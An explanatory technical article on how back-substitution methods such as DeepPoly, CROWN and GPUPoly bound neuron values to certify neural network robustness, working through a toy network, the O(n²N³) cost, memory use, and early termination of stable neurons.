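# The Cost of Back-Substitution in Neural Network Verification, and How It Is Scaled on GPUs

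## What does back-substitution compute, and why does it start from every layer?

Neural network verification tries to prove how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs, whereas testing only checks a sample of them. One standard procedure is back-substitution, which starts from the formula for a neuron's value and rewrites it one layer at a time until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a range that the neuron's value must stay within. Two methods, CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), made the procedure popular, and it is still heavily used. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), which reports the results of the field's yearly competition, lists alpha-beta-CROWN in first place. That verifier's bounds are derived from CROWN's.

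The usual question is whether an image classifier is robust to small changes in pixel values. The classifier computes one score per label and outputs the label with the highest score. If every pixel value of a correctly classified image can move up or down by at most some small number ε, the possible images form a box, with one interval per pixel value. The network is *robust* on that box if it gives every image in the box the same label as the original.

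There are too many images to answer this by trying them all. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) count 3^3072 of them for a small colour picture with 3,072 pixel values, each of which can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down. Exact solvers exist, but the problem is NP-complete, and their running time can increase sharply as networks grow. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, which introduced CROWN, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) mention a solver that can take several hours on a network with 300 neurons.

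Back-substitution saves time by computing approximate ranges. Rounding errors aside, these ranges may be wider than the true ones but never narrower, so any network they prove robust is robust. If the proof fails, the network may still be robust.

### Layers, lines and intervals

These networks alternate between affine layers and ReLU layers. In an *affine layer*, such as a fully connected or convolutional layer, each neuron is a weighted sum of the neurons in the previous layer plus a constant. A *ReLU layer* applies the function max(x, 0) to each neuron, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Verifiers treat the two as separate layers, so one neuron in an ordinary network diagram becomes two variables, one before the ReLU and one after it.

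*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepPoly, which keeps four bounds for each neuron. Two are linear expressions in earlier neurons, a lower bound and an upper bound. The other two are the *concrete bounds*, numbers l and u between which the neuron's value must lie. DeepPoly computes the concrete bounds by replacing the variables in the linear bounds with intervals.

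For an affine neuron the linear bounds are free: both equal the weighted sum itself. All the approximation happens at the ReLU, and how much of it happens depends on the concrete bounds of the ReLU's input x. If l ≥ 0, the output equals x. If u ≤ 0, the output is 0. Either way the neuron is *stable*, and one straight line describes it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is *unstable*: the ReLU's graph has its kink inside the interval, and no single line fits. DeepPoly then encloses the graph between two lines, which together make up a *linear relaxation*. The upper line joins the two end points of the graph:

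ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The lower line is λx, and any slope λ from 0 to 1 is valid. Singh and colleagues choose whichever of 0 and 1 gives the smaller area between the two lines. The area is u(u − l)/2 for slope 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for slope 1, so they choose slope 1 when the interval extends further above zero than below it.

Both lower lines are valid, and keeping both would be more precise, but every later substitution would then have to try each one. A sum of two unstable neurons would have four lower bounds, and a sum of p would have 2^p. With one lower line per neuron, there is always just one lower bound.

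### The substitution rule

Suppose that a neuron y has the upper bound

y ≤ w1·z1 + … + wm·zm + c

where the z's are neurons of some earlier layer. Each z has linear bounds of its own over the layer before that. To move the bound on y back by one layer, look at the sign of each coefficient. Where it is positive, put in the upper bound of that z; where it is negative, put in the lower bound. For a lower bound on y the choice is the other way round. The reason is school algebra: multiplying an inequality by a negative number flips it, and −z is at its largest when z is at its smallest.

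The same rule gives a concrete upper bound on y when u replaces every z with a positive coefficient and l replaces every z with a negative one. Back-substitution can do this at each layer it reaches, so each step can produce a *candidate bound*. Müller and colleagues describe the algorithm as computing a candidate at every step and returning the best one, meaning the smallest upper bound and the largest lower bound.

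### A network small enough for pencil and paper

Singh and colleagues explain DeepPoly on a toy network, and Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, work through it again with one choice made differently. Both inputs, x1 and x2, range over [−1, 1]. The rest is:

- x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2
- x5 = ReLU(x3) and x6 = ReLU(x4)
- x7 = x5 + x6 and x8 = x5 − x6
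- x9 = ReLU(x7) and x10 = ReLU(x8)
- x11 = x9 + x10 + 1

The first affine layer sits directly on the inputs, and inserting their intervals gives [−2, 2] for both x3 and x4. So x5 and x6 are unstable, and their upper lines are 0.5·x3 + 1 and 0.5·x4 + 1. For the lower lines there is a tie, since the intervals reach equally far in both directions. Singh and colleagues break it with slope 0, Zhong and colleagues with slope 1. With slope 1, which the rest of this example uses,

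x3 ≤ x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 and x4 ≤ x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1.

As concrete bounds for x5 and x6, Zhong and colleagues take [0, 2], because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. (Singh and colleagues would write −2 instead of 0 when the slope is 1. They require the interval to contain everything that the two lines permit, and the line x3 goes down to −2.)

Now take the upper bound of x8 = x5 − x6. The coefficient of x5 is positive, so its upper line goes in. The coefficient of x6 is negative, so its lower line, x4, goes in. The result is x8 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 − x4. Replacing x3 and x4 by their sums turns this into x8 ≤ −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1, which is at most 3 on the input box. The full run for both neurons looks like this:

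| Variables in the bound | Linear bounds of x7 | Candidate for x7 | Linear bounds of x8 | Candidate for x8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x5, x6 | x5 + x6 (exact) | [0, 4] | x5 − x6 (exact) | [−2, 2] |
| x3, x4 | from x3 + x4 to 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2 | [−4, 4] | from x3 − 0.5·x4 − 1 to 0.5·x3 − x4 + 1 | [−4, 4] |
| x1, x2 | from 2·x1 to x1 + 2 | [−2, 3] | from 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1 to −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1 | [−3, 3] |

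Keeping the best of each column gives x7 in [0, 3] and x8 in [−2, 2].

The two neurons behave quite differently on the way back. The upper bound of x7 stays at 4 for two steps and drops to 3 only at the input. A value of 4 would need x5 = 2 and x6 = 2 together. The first requires x2 = 1 and the second x2 = −1, so no input does both, but neither the intervals of x5 and x6 nor those of x3 and x4 contain that fact. It appears once the bound is in terms of x1 and x2, where +0.5·x2 and −0.5·x2 cancel. Cancellation of this kind is the whole reason for going back so far. (Even 3 is not tight: the true maximum of x7 is 2. The remaining gap comes from the two relaxed ReLUs.)

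For x8, the first candidate, [−2, 2], is the tightest. It is the exact range of x8, so no later step could improve on it. The later candidates are looser because the later steps replace x5 ≥ 0 with x5 ≥ x3, which permits negative values, and likewise for x6. A single step back can both gain precision through cancellation and lose it through relaxation, so the candidate from the input layer is not always the tightest. It may therefore be possible to stop early, for some neurons without losing any precision.

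How much the intermediate candidates matter depends on details such as how the tie between slopes 0 and 1 is broken. With slope 0, the last step alone already gives [0, 3] for x7 and [−2, 2] for x8. With slope 1, it would give only the looser bounds [−2, 3] and [−3, 3]. The formal rule that Singh and colleagues state uses only the last bound.

DeepPoly and CROWN, which two groups published within months of each other, differ by about this much. In CROWN, for instance, Zhang and colleagues give a tie slope 1, so the two published versions differ on this toy network. Otherwise the names are nearly interchangeable. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) call DeepPoly "mathematically identical to CROWN". In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues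 (2019) derive both from a greedy layer-by-layer solution of the same relaxed optimization problem, in which the lower and upper lines of a ReLU may have different slopes.

### Why the output is not the only starting point

Back-substitution has to bound x7 and x8 before it can bound the output, even though the verification question is only about the output. A run that starts from x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 immediately reaches two ReLUs and needs their lines to continue. Those lines depend on the concrete bounds of x7 and x8. Computing these bounds requires the lines of x5 and x6, which in turn depend on the bounds of x3 and x4.

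The tightness of these *intermediate bounds* also matters. With x7 in [0, 3], the next ReLU is stable and x9 = x7 exactly. With the last candidate alone, [−2, 3], the same ReLU would count as unstable, and x9 could lie anywhere between x7 and 0.6·x7 + 1.2. For x10, which is unstable either way, the interval [−2, 2] gives the upper line 0.5·x8 + 1, while [−3, 3] would raise that line by half a unit. Any slack in a hidden layer's bounds carries into the relaxation of the next ReLU and into every later bound computed through that ReLU. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) likewise describes intermediate bounds as determining both which neurons are stable and the relaxation in the layers that follow.

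The analysis moves forward through the network, and at each affine layer it runs backward to the input. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this in its account of CROWN as "Outer forward pass, inner backward pass". There are other ways to get intermediate bounds. The one that takes the least computation is *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which pushes one interval per neuron forward and carries no relations between neurons. On the toy network, it gives [0, 4] for x7. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the recursive approach, which treats each hidden neuron as if it were the output, as the simplest and the tightest. This approach also takes a lot of computation, since, as Salman and colleagues point out, a practical network can have millions of neurons and hence millions of such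 sub-problems.

The last run of back-substitution starts from the property to be proved. In Singh and colleagues' version, the toy network has a second output, x12 = x10, and the claim is that x11 always exceeds x12. The outputs' separate intervals can't prove this, because the lower bound of x11 is 1 and the upper bound of x12 is 2. Singh and colleagues therefore treat the difference x11 − x12 as one more affine neuron and run back-substitution on it. The x10 terms cancel, leaving x9 + 1. Since x9 lies in [0, 3], the difference lies in [1, 4], so it is positive on the whole box and the network is robust there.

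In practice, back-substitution processes all neurons of a layer together. Müller and colleagues collect the neurons' bounds in a *coefficient matrix* M^k, with one row for each neuron under analysis and one column for each neuron of the earlier layer k. For the upper bounds of x7 and x8, the rows start as (1, 1) and (1, −1) over x5 and x6. They become (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −1) over x3 and x4, and finally (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1.5) over the inputs, with the constants kept separately. To cross an affine layer, back-substitution multiplies M^k by that layer's weight matrix.

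Back-substitution resembles *backpropagation*, the procedure that computes gradients in training, but Müller and colleagues warn against confusing the two. Both go backward through the network and multiply by the same weight matrices, and Li and colleagues say that one backward bound computation for a single output takes about as long as one gradient pass. The two procedures differ in what is known at each ReLU. Backpropagation concerns one particular input, and an ordinary forward evaluation has already shown which side of zero each neuron is on, so the slope of every ReLU, 0 or 1, is known. Back-substitution covers a box of inputs, and a neuron can change sides within the box, so a single evaluation cannot determine which side it is on for every input.

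Training needs one backward pass per example, starting from a single number, the loss. A DeepPoly analysis of a network with n affine layers needs n backward passes, one starting from each layer. Each pass from a hidden layer carries back a row of coefficients for every neuron in that layer, so the work grows much faster than the network.

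## How does the cost grow with depth and width?

Matrix multiplication takes up nearly all of back-substitution's running time. The running time therefore depends on the network's depth, which determines how many matrix products the analysis needs, and on its width, which determines how large each product is.

### One step as a matrix product

Number the affine layers from 1 to n and call the input layer 0. Suppose the analysis is bounding the neurons of layer ℓ and has carried their coefficient matrix M^k back to an earlier layer k. A second matrix, F^k, holds the linear bounds of layer k over layer k − 1, so for an affine layer it is just the weight matrix. Müller and colleagues write the substitution as

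M^(k−1) = M^k · F^k

In the last step of the toy network, the rows of F are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the row (0.5, 0.5) for x7 becomes (0.5 + 0.5, 0.5 − 0.5) = (1, 0). The x2 terms cancel in the sum that produces the second entry.

If every layer has N neurons, the matrix product has N² entries, each a sum of N terms. So one step through an affine layer takes N³ multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition).

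Crossing a ReLU layer takes far less computation than crossing an affine layer. The upper and lower lines that bound a ReLU involve only one earlier neuron, so there is nothing to sum over. Back-substitution multiplies each coefficient by the slope of the upper or lower line, depending on the coefficient's sign, and adds any intercept term to that row's constant. This takes about N² operations. With 500 neurons per layer, the ReLU layer takes 250,000 operations and the affine layer takes 125 million, so the estimate can ignore the ReLU steps.

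### Counting the products

A run that starts from layer ℓ begins with that layer's own weight matrix, which already expresses its neurons in terms of the layer before. No product is necessary yet. The run then has to cross layers ℓ − 1, ℓ − 2 and so on down to layer 1, with one product for each, or ℓ − 1 products in all. The first layer needs none, the second needs one, and the last needs n − 1. Over the whole network this adds up to

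0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2

products of N³ multiply-adds each, hence O(n²N³). Lower and upper bounds need separate coefficient matrices, because the ReLU steps treat them differently. That doubles the work without changing how it grows.

For comparison, evaluating the network on one input (a forward pass) multiplies a vector by n weight matrices and takes about nN² multiply-adds. The following table is for networks with 500 neurons in every layer, including the input.

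| Affine layers | Matrix products | Multiply-adds per bound direction | Multiply-adds in a forward pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 1.9 billion | 1.5 million | 1,250 |
| 17 | 136 | 17 billion | 4.25 million | 4,000 |
| 34 | 561 | 70 billion | 8.5 million | 8,250 |

Going from 17 to 34 layers doubles the computation for the forward pass and roughly quadruples it for back-substitution. Doubling the width instead would multiply the computation by four for the forward pass and by eight for back-substitution.

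The ratio in the last column is (n − 1)N/2, a little under half the number of neurons in the affine layers. Carrying one row back to the input takes as many multiply-adds as a forward pass through the layers it crosses. Each neuron has its own row, and the average row crosses about half the network, so a full analysis takes about half a forward pass of work per neuron for each bound direction.

Most classifiers have far fewer outputs than hidden neurons, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, count the output layer separately for that reason. If the six-layer network has ten outputs, the final run carries back only ten rows and takes 12.5 million multiply-adds. The hidden layers still need ten full-size products, or 1.25 billion. So about 99% of the work goes into intermediate bounds, and only 1% into the property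 that the user wants to prove. (CROWN-IBP, the method which that paper introduces, gets its intermediate bounds from interval bound propagation and so avoids the 99%.)

### Why the runs cannot share their products

All of these runs multiply by the weight matrices of the same early layers, which seems wasteful. Combining a few layers once and reusing the result might avoid the repeated work.

The ReLU is the obstacle, because the sign of a neuron's coefficient determines whether its upper or lower line is substituted, and that sign can differ from one starting neuron to the next. In the toy network, for example, the output satisfies x11 ≤ x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2. Substituting one layer at a time turns the right-hand side into 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2. The neuron x6 enters twice, with coefficient 1 through x7 and −0.5 through x8, and these add up to 0.5 before a line is substituted for x6. Continuing to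 the input gives an upper bound of 5.5 on x11.

If the analysis reuses the finished bounds x7 ≤ x1 + 2 and x8 ≤ −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1, the two occurrences of x6 can no longer cancel, because the upper line has already replaced x6 in the first bound and the lower line has replaced it in the second. The upper bound of x11 then rises to 6. Zhong and colleagues, who work through this example, accept such losses of precision for speed in BBPoly, a variant of DeepPoly that stores summaries of blocks of layers. Without a limit on the number of steps, these summaries reduce the cost only by a constant factor, so it remains O(n²N³).

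The runs also have to happen in order, since each one needs the bounds from earlier runs. A GPU can process all rows of one product at the same time, but it must still compute the n(n − 1)/2 products one after another. On a narrow network, where a single product is too small to use the whole GPU, adding layers may therefore increase the running time more than expected from the operation count, and adding width may increase it less.

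### Memory

The memory needed for coefficient matrices grows with the network's width but not its depth. A dense matrix between two layers of N neurons has N² entries, and M^k can be discarded once M^(k−1) is complete.

Memory use grows with the square of the width, which can be enough to exhaust a GPU. A convolutional layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 positions has 65,536 neurons, so a dense matrix between two such layers has about 4.3 billion entries. At four bytes per entry (single precision), the matrix takes about 17 GB, more than the 16 GB on the GPU that Müller and colleagues used. Each step also has to read one matrix while writing the next, which doubles the memory needed, and handling lower and upper bounds together doubles it again.

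The rows do not depend on each other, so a verifier can process them in batches. With 4,096 rows at a time, for example, each matrix needs only 1.1 GB. Müller and colleagues divide their matrices in this way when a network is too large for the GPU. The analysis can then run despite the shortage of memory, with the same number of multiply-adds, although smaller batches leave less work to do in parallel.

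Some storage does grow with depth, because later runs need the linear bounds of all earlier layers. Zhong and colleagues attribute DeepPoly's high memory use to its keeping the linear bounds of every neuron until the analysis ends.

### Where the formula misleads

The O(n²N³) estimate assumes that every layer has N neurons, the size of the largest layer, but layer sizes differ in real networks. If layer k has N_k neurons, back-substitution from layer ℓ takes N_ℓ · N_k · N_(k−1) multiply-adds to pass through layer k. The total for one bound direction is the sum of these terms over all pairs with k < ℓ. One wide layer can account for most of this total, and that layer may be the input.

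Timings by Zhong and colleagues support this. They ran DeepPoly on two fully connected networks, each with six hidden layers of 500 neurons. One classifies MNIST images (handwritten digits, 784 pixel values) and the other CIFAR10 images (small colour pictures, 3,072 pixel values). The formula with N = 500 gives the same cost for both. Counting the real layer sizes gives 2.2 billion multiply-adds per direction for MNIST and 5.1 billion for CIFAR10, a factor of 2.3. The average time per image was 7.2 to 9.5 seconds for MNIST, depending on the perturbation size ε, and 22.3 to 22.8 seconds for CIFAR10. The measured factor is therefore between 2.3 and 3.1, about as close to the calculated one as can be expected, since the perturbation sizes also differed between the two networks.

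With convolutional layers, the number of operations can grow more slowly than the cube of the width. Each neuron in such a layer depends on a small window of the previous layer, so F^k consists mostly of zeros, which GPUPoly's algorithms skip. If the window and the number of channels stay fixed while the image gets larger, the number of nonzero weights grows in proportion to N. One row then takes on the order of N operations per layer, and all N rows together take N² instead of N³. The same CPU experiments include two six-layer convolutional networks for MNIST, with 48,064 and 88,544 neurons. At ε = 0.12, DeepPoly took 34 seconds per image on the smaller network and 134 seconds on the larger. That is a factor of 3.9, which is closer to the square of the size ratio (3.4) than to its cube (6.3). This is consistent with roughly quadratic growth, but the evidence is weak because there are only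 two networks and they differ in more than size.

The formula also leaves out stable neurons. A neuron that is always off contributes nothing to later layers, so its coefficient becomes zero at the ReLU and a sparse implementation can skip it from then on. A verifier can also omit the rows of neurons it already knows to be stable. The number of stable neurons depends on the weights and on ε, so the running time can change while depth and width stay the same. On the larger of the two convolutional networks, DeepPoly's average time rose from 134 seconds at ε = 0.12 to 198 seconds at ε = 0.22, probably because a wider input box leaves fewer neurons stable.

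### Do running times follow the law?

Several of the published timings discussed here allow a rough comparison of networks of different depths, but none come from a clean test, which would vary the depth and keep everything else fixed, including the share of stable neurons.

The closest thing to a direct test of the formula is in *Certified but Private*, where Zhong and colleagues time CROWN on a single processor core. Their MNIST networks have two, three or four affine layers, with 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer, and the ReLU versions took about 0.06, 0.22 and 0.44 seconds. These times grow roughly in line with the formula's 1, 3 and 6 matrix products, but this is partly luck, because the last layer has only ten neurons and the final run therefore needs very little computation. With the real layer sizes, the counts are about 8 million, 840 million and 2.7 billion multiply-adds per direction.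 By that count, going from three layers to four should multiply the work by 3.3, but the measured time only doubled. With runs this short, fixed overheads and the efficiency of the matrix routines probably matter as much as the arithmetic.

*On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022) has timings for α-CROWN, an extension of CROWN that repeats the bound computation while adjusting the slopes of the lower lines. At the same ε, the reported time is 38 seconds for a six-layer network with 100 neurons per layer and 88 seconds for a nine-layer one. That is a factor of 2.3, and the number of products grows by a factor of 2.4, from 15 to 36. Width does not fit nearly as well. Six layers of 200 neurons took 93 seconds, 2.4 times as long as six layers of 100, although a cubic law would give a factor of eight. (The ε was smaller for the wider network, which may account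 for part of the difference.)

On large networks, running time can depart from the quadratic law. Müller and colleagues timed GPUPoly on residual networks, which are convolutional networks with extra connections that skip layers. Some were trained with PGD, which uses adversarial examples, and others with DiffAI, which optimizes bounds on the network's behaviour and tends to leave few unstable neurons. From 12 to 18 layers, the number of products grows by a factor of 2.3. The median time rose from 11.7 to 397 seconds for the PGD networks, a factor of 34, and from 4.03 to 16.9 milliseconds for the DiffAI networks, a factor of 4.2. From 18 to 34 layers, the number of products grows by a factor of 3.7, but the time for the DiffAI networks only doubled, to 34.5 milliseconds.

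Some of this is due to width, since the 18-layer networks have 558,000 neurons and the 12-layer ones have 311,000. But width cannot explain the gap between the two 18-layer networks, which have the same number of layers and neurons. The PGD network took more than 20,000 times as long as the DiffAI network, even with an ε about sixteen times smaller. GPUPoly stops working on a neuron once it is known to be stable, and it can do this much more often in the DiffAI network.

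n²N³ is a sound upper limit on how the work grows, and a reasonable guide for fully connected networks when most neurons go all the way back to the input. It is a poor predictor of how long a particular network takes to verify, which can depend more on the number of rows that must be carried back to the input than on the depth.

### DeepPoly on an 18-layer network

The original DeepPoly made no use of this and carried out the complete back-substitution for every neuron that feeds a ReLU, stable or not. Zhong and colleagues ran it on a DiffAI-trained ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers and 558,000 neurons, on a machine with a 24-core CPU and 64 GB of memory. One image took about 29 hours at ε = 0.002, and one took about 41 hours at ε = 8/255 (roughly 0.031). These are single measurements because repeating them for 100 test images would have taken too long. In their main experiments,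 which had a limit of three hours per image, DeepPoly did not finish any images on this network.

They also measured peak memory use of 20.6 GB on the first test image at ε = 8/255. This figure is from Linux's VmPeak counter, which records the address space a program has reserved, so the program may have used less physical memory. Even 20.6 GB fitted comfortably in the machine's 64 GB, so the obstacle on that CPU was time, not memory.

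Those running times are now out of date. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a system that prepares the analysis for a given network architecture in advance and stores coefficient matrices as sparse blocks. Scepter completes the DeepPoly analysis of VGG-16, a convolutional network with 13.6 million neurons, within a 1,000-second limit on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. Even on a CPU, it is on average 87 times faster than ERAN, the software package that contains the original DeepPoly, on the networks that both can finish analyzing.

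## Which neurons can be dropped without weakening the result?

A verifier computes concrete bounds l and u for a hidden neuron mainly to choose the lines that enclose its ReLU. If the neuron is unstable, the upper line depends on both bounds because it passes through the ReLU's values at l and u. If the neuron is stable, a single line describes its ReLU exactly, and the choice of line depends only on the interval's sign. The line is the same for [0, 3] and [0, 4], so tighter bounds cannot improve it.

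Müller and colleagues use this for *early termination*. They stop back-substitution for a neuron once zero no longer lies strictly between its bounds, and remove the neuron's row from the coefficient matrix.

One candidate with no negative numbers is enough to prove that a neuron is never negative, because every candidate is a valid bound. In the toy network, the candidates for x7 were [0, 4], [−4, 4] and [−2, 3], in that order. The first proves that x7 is never negative, even though the other two include negative numbers.

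Dropping the row skips only the computation of x7's own bounds. The neuron stays in the network, so later runs still pass through it and their matrices still have a column for it. The work in a run is proportional to the number of rows, so if nine out of ten neurons in a layer are stable from the start, the run needs only a tenth of the multiply-adds. Dropping a row halfway through a run saves only the remaining steps for that row.

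### GPUPoly's order of work

To drop a row before back-substitution begins, a verifier needs bounds from somewhere else. GPUPoly takes them from interval bound propagation and then works through the network as follows:

1. A forward interval pass gives every hidden neuron a first interval.
2. At each ReLU layer, GPUPoly copies the rows of the neurons that may still be unstable into a smaller matrix, along with a list of the neurons they belong to.
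3. It runs back-substitution on the smaller matrix. Along the way it regularly recomputes the concrete bounds and removes the rows of neurons that turn out to be stable.
4. It assigns the new intervals to their neurons, and another forward interval pass updates the layers that follow. Then it moves on to the next ReLU layer.

On the toy network, the first pass gives [0, 4] for x7 and [−2, 2] for x8. GPUPoly's method would therefore start a run for x8 only, with one row instead of two.

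The update in step 4 matters in deep networks. Interval propagation gets looser with every layer, so a single pass at the start could make most neurons in the late layers look unstable. After an update, the next layer's intervals start from the back-substitution results and go through only one affine layer of interval arithmetic.

If no neurons are stable, GPUPoly still runs the full analysis, in addition to the checks. Müller and colleagues describe the running time of these checks as negligible compared with back-substitution.

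### BoxPoly, and how much work disappears

In the paper on Scepter, Singh and colleagues call this variant of DeepPoly *BoxPoly*. It keeps a neuron's interval bounds if they already show that the neuron is stable, and uses back-substitution for the rest. They list GPUPoly and the library auto_LiRPA among its implementations. Scepter's version can process several images in one batch, and a neuron then keeps its interval bounds only if it is stable for every image. Back-substitution may therefore skip fewer neurons in larger batches.

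Scepter runs both DeepPoly and BoxPoly with the same network, hardware and ε, so its timings show the effect of skipping stable neurons.

| Network | ε | DeepPoly, per image | BoxPoly, per image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, DiffAI | 0.001 | 45.5 s | 0.297 s | 153 |
| ResNet18, DiffAI | 0.001 | 8.02 s | 0.146 s | 55 |
| ResNet18, PGD | 0.00004 | 8.36 s | 5.01 s | 1.7 |
| VGG-16 | 0.000075 | 909 s | 509 s | 1.8 |
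| Fully connected, 110 neurons | 0.004 | 0.030 ms | 0.040 ms | 0.75 |

The two ResNet18 networks take almost the same time with DeepPoly, which drops no neurons in either case. With BoxPoly, the DiffAI network is 34 times faster than the PGD network, even though its ε is 25 times larger. This supports the earlier explanation for the large gap between GPUPoly's times on these two kinds of network. On the smallest network, BoxPoly is slower than DeepPoly because selecting neurons takes time and there is little work to save.

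In the same experiments, GPUPoly took 492 seconds per image with DeepPoly on the DiffAI-trained ResNet34, about 1,200 times as long as the 0.41 seconds it took with BoxPoly.

### Is the result really the same?

Müller and colleagues state that early termination guarantees the same result as the original algorithm. They argue that because GPUPoly visits the ReLU layers in order, each run uses the best possible linear bounds for the layers before it. This argument covers the linear bounds but not the intervals, since a neuron whose run ends early, or never starts, can keep a looser interval than a complete run would have given it. Whether this affects the result depends on where the verifier gets its concrete bounds.

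During back-substitution, the original DeepPoly rule reads intervals only at the input, and *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025), which presents the Neuton analysis framework, describes DeepPoly the same way. A hidden neuron's interval is then used only to choose the lines of its ReLU, and any interval that shows the neuron to be stable gives the same line. If the complete and shortened analyses find the same neurons stable, all their later bounds are identical.

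The argument fails if the verifier keeps the best candidate bound from all steps, as Müller and colleagues describe, because a candidate computed at a hidden layer uses the intervals of that layer's neurons, including the stable ones.

The toy network shows the difference if it gets one more neuron, z = x9 − x10, which is not in the published versions. As before, ties between slopes go to slope 1. A complete analysis has x7 in [0, 3] and x8 in [−2, 2]. With early termination, x7 stays at [0, 4]. In both cases x9 = x7, x10 lies in [0, 2], and the lower line of x10 is x8. The upper bound of z then develops like this:

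| Variables in the bound | Upper bound of z | Candidate if x7 is in [0, 3] | Candidate if x7 is in [0, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|
| x9, x10 | x9 − x10 | 3 | 4 |
| x7, x8 | x7 − x8 | 5 | 6 |
| x5, x6 | 2·x6 | 4 | 4 |
| x3, x4 | x4 + 2 | 4 | 4 |
| x1, x2 | x1 − x2 + 2 | 4 | 4 |

The complete analysis proves z ≤ 3, while the shortened one proves only z ≤ 4. Both bounds are valid, since the true maximum is 2. The linear bounds in the second column are the same for both analyses. The tighter bound on z comes from the stored interval of x7, whose upper bound the complete run tightened from 4 to 3 at the input. The run for z cannot recover this improvement, because substituting x8 for x10 changes the coefficients of x5 and x6, so the terms that cancelled in the run for x7 no longer cancel.

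If z were a hidden neuron followed by a ReLU, the difference would carry over to later layers. The lower bound of z is −1 in both analyses, so the ReLU's upper line would be 0.75·z + 0.75 in the complete analysis and 0.8·z + 0.8 in the shortened one.

The gap depends on the slope chosen. With slope 0, the lower line of x10 is 0, so z ≤ x9 = x7. Further back-substitution gives z ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. Both analyses then prove z ≤ 3.

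Early termination can also improve the result. Suppose that ties go to slope 1 and the complete analysis reads its bounds only at the input. It gets [−2, 3] for x7, treats the ReLU as unstable, and ends with z ≤ 4.4. If the analysis instead begins with an interval pass, that pass shows that x7 is never negative. The ReLU is therefore stable, so the analysis uses x9 = x7 and gets z ≤ 4.

In practice such differences seem to matter little. Müller and colleagues report that GPUPoly and DeepPoly have the same precision, and they give one shared count of proved images for each of the six networks they compare. Across these networks, each verifier proved 1,687 of 2,215 correctly classified images robust. A looser bound that leaves the verdict unchanged would not affect these counts. In the original toy problem, for example, a complete analysis bounds the difference x11 − x12 = x9 + 1 to [1, 4]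 and a shortened one bounds it to [1, 5], and both prove robustness.

### A stronger check during the run

The earlier a verifier finds that a neuron is stable, the more work it saves. A check that inserts the current layer's intervals takes little computation but ignores all relations between that layer's neurons. *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that keeps some of these relations.

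The method first computes *forward bounds*, which are linear lower and upper bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's inputs. It computes them layer by layer in a single forward pass. They are usually looser than the bounds from back-substitution, but verifiers often already compute them as a rough first analysis.

Suppose back-substitution from layer i has reached layer j, so the coefficient matrix expresses the bounds of layer i in terms of the neurons of layer j. The method then replaces each neuron of layer j with its stored upper or lower forward bound, depending on the sign of the coefficient. This step, which Kouvaros and colleagues call *fast propagation*, expresses the bounds in terms of the input with one matrix product. Inserting the input intervals gives concrete bounds for layer i. If a neuron's lower bound is at least 0 or its upper bound is at most 0, the neuron is stable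 and the method removes its row from the matrix. The remaining rows continue from layer j by ordinary back-substitution.

For x7 = x5 + x6 in the toy network, the intervals of x5 and x6 give an upper bound of 4. Their forward upper bounds, 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 and 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1, add up to x1 + 2, so the jump immediately gives an upper bound of 3, which ordinary back-substitution finds only when it reaches the input. If the network also subtracted 3.5 from x7, the interval check would leave the neuron unstable with an upper bound of 0.5, while the jump would show that the neuron is always off, with an upper bound of −0.5.

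Kouvaros and colleagues use nearly the same toy network for their own example, with ties going to slope 0. After x9 and x10 they add the neurons x9 + x10 and −x9 − x10, each with a ReLU behind it. The jump gives lower bounds of 0 and −5, so the row for x9 + x10 leaves the matrix and the other one stays. (The corresponding upper bound for −x9 − x10 is 0, which shows that this neuron is stable too.)

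A jump reuses finished bounds, so it can be less precise than a complete run. The same reuse loosened the bound on x11 in the earlier example. Dynamic back-substitution avoids this loss by using the jump only to test for stability. It takes the final bounds of an unstable neuron only from a complete run to the input, so the looser intervals of stable neurons do not affect them.

### When is a jump worth its cost?

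Let s_k be the number of neurons in layer k, with s_0 for the number of inputs. The jump multiplies a matrix of size s_i × s_j by one of size s_j × s_0, so its cost is O(s_i·s_j·s_0). If it removes η rows, these rows no longer have to cross the remaining layers, which saves

η·(s_j·s_(j−1) + … + s_1·s_0)

multiply-adds. The difficulty is that η is unknown before the jump. Kouvaros and colleagues estimate it by inserting the intervals of layer j, much as GPUPoly does, and counting the neurons that this simpler check shows to be stable. They treat the count as a lower limit on what the jump would find. At each step, their heuristic compares the estimated savings with the cost of the jump to decide whether to make it.

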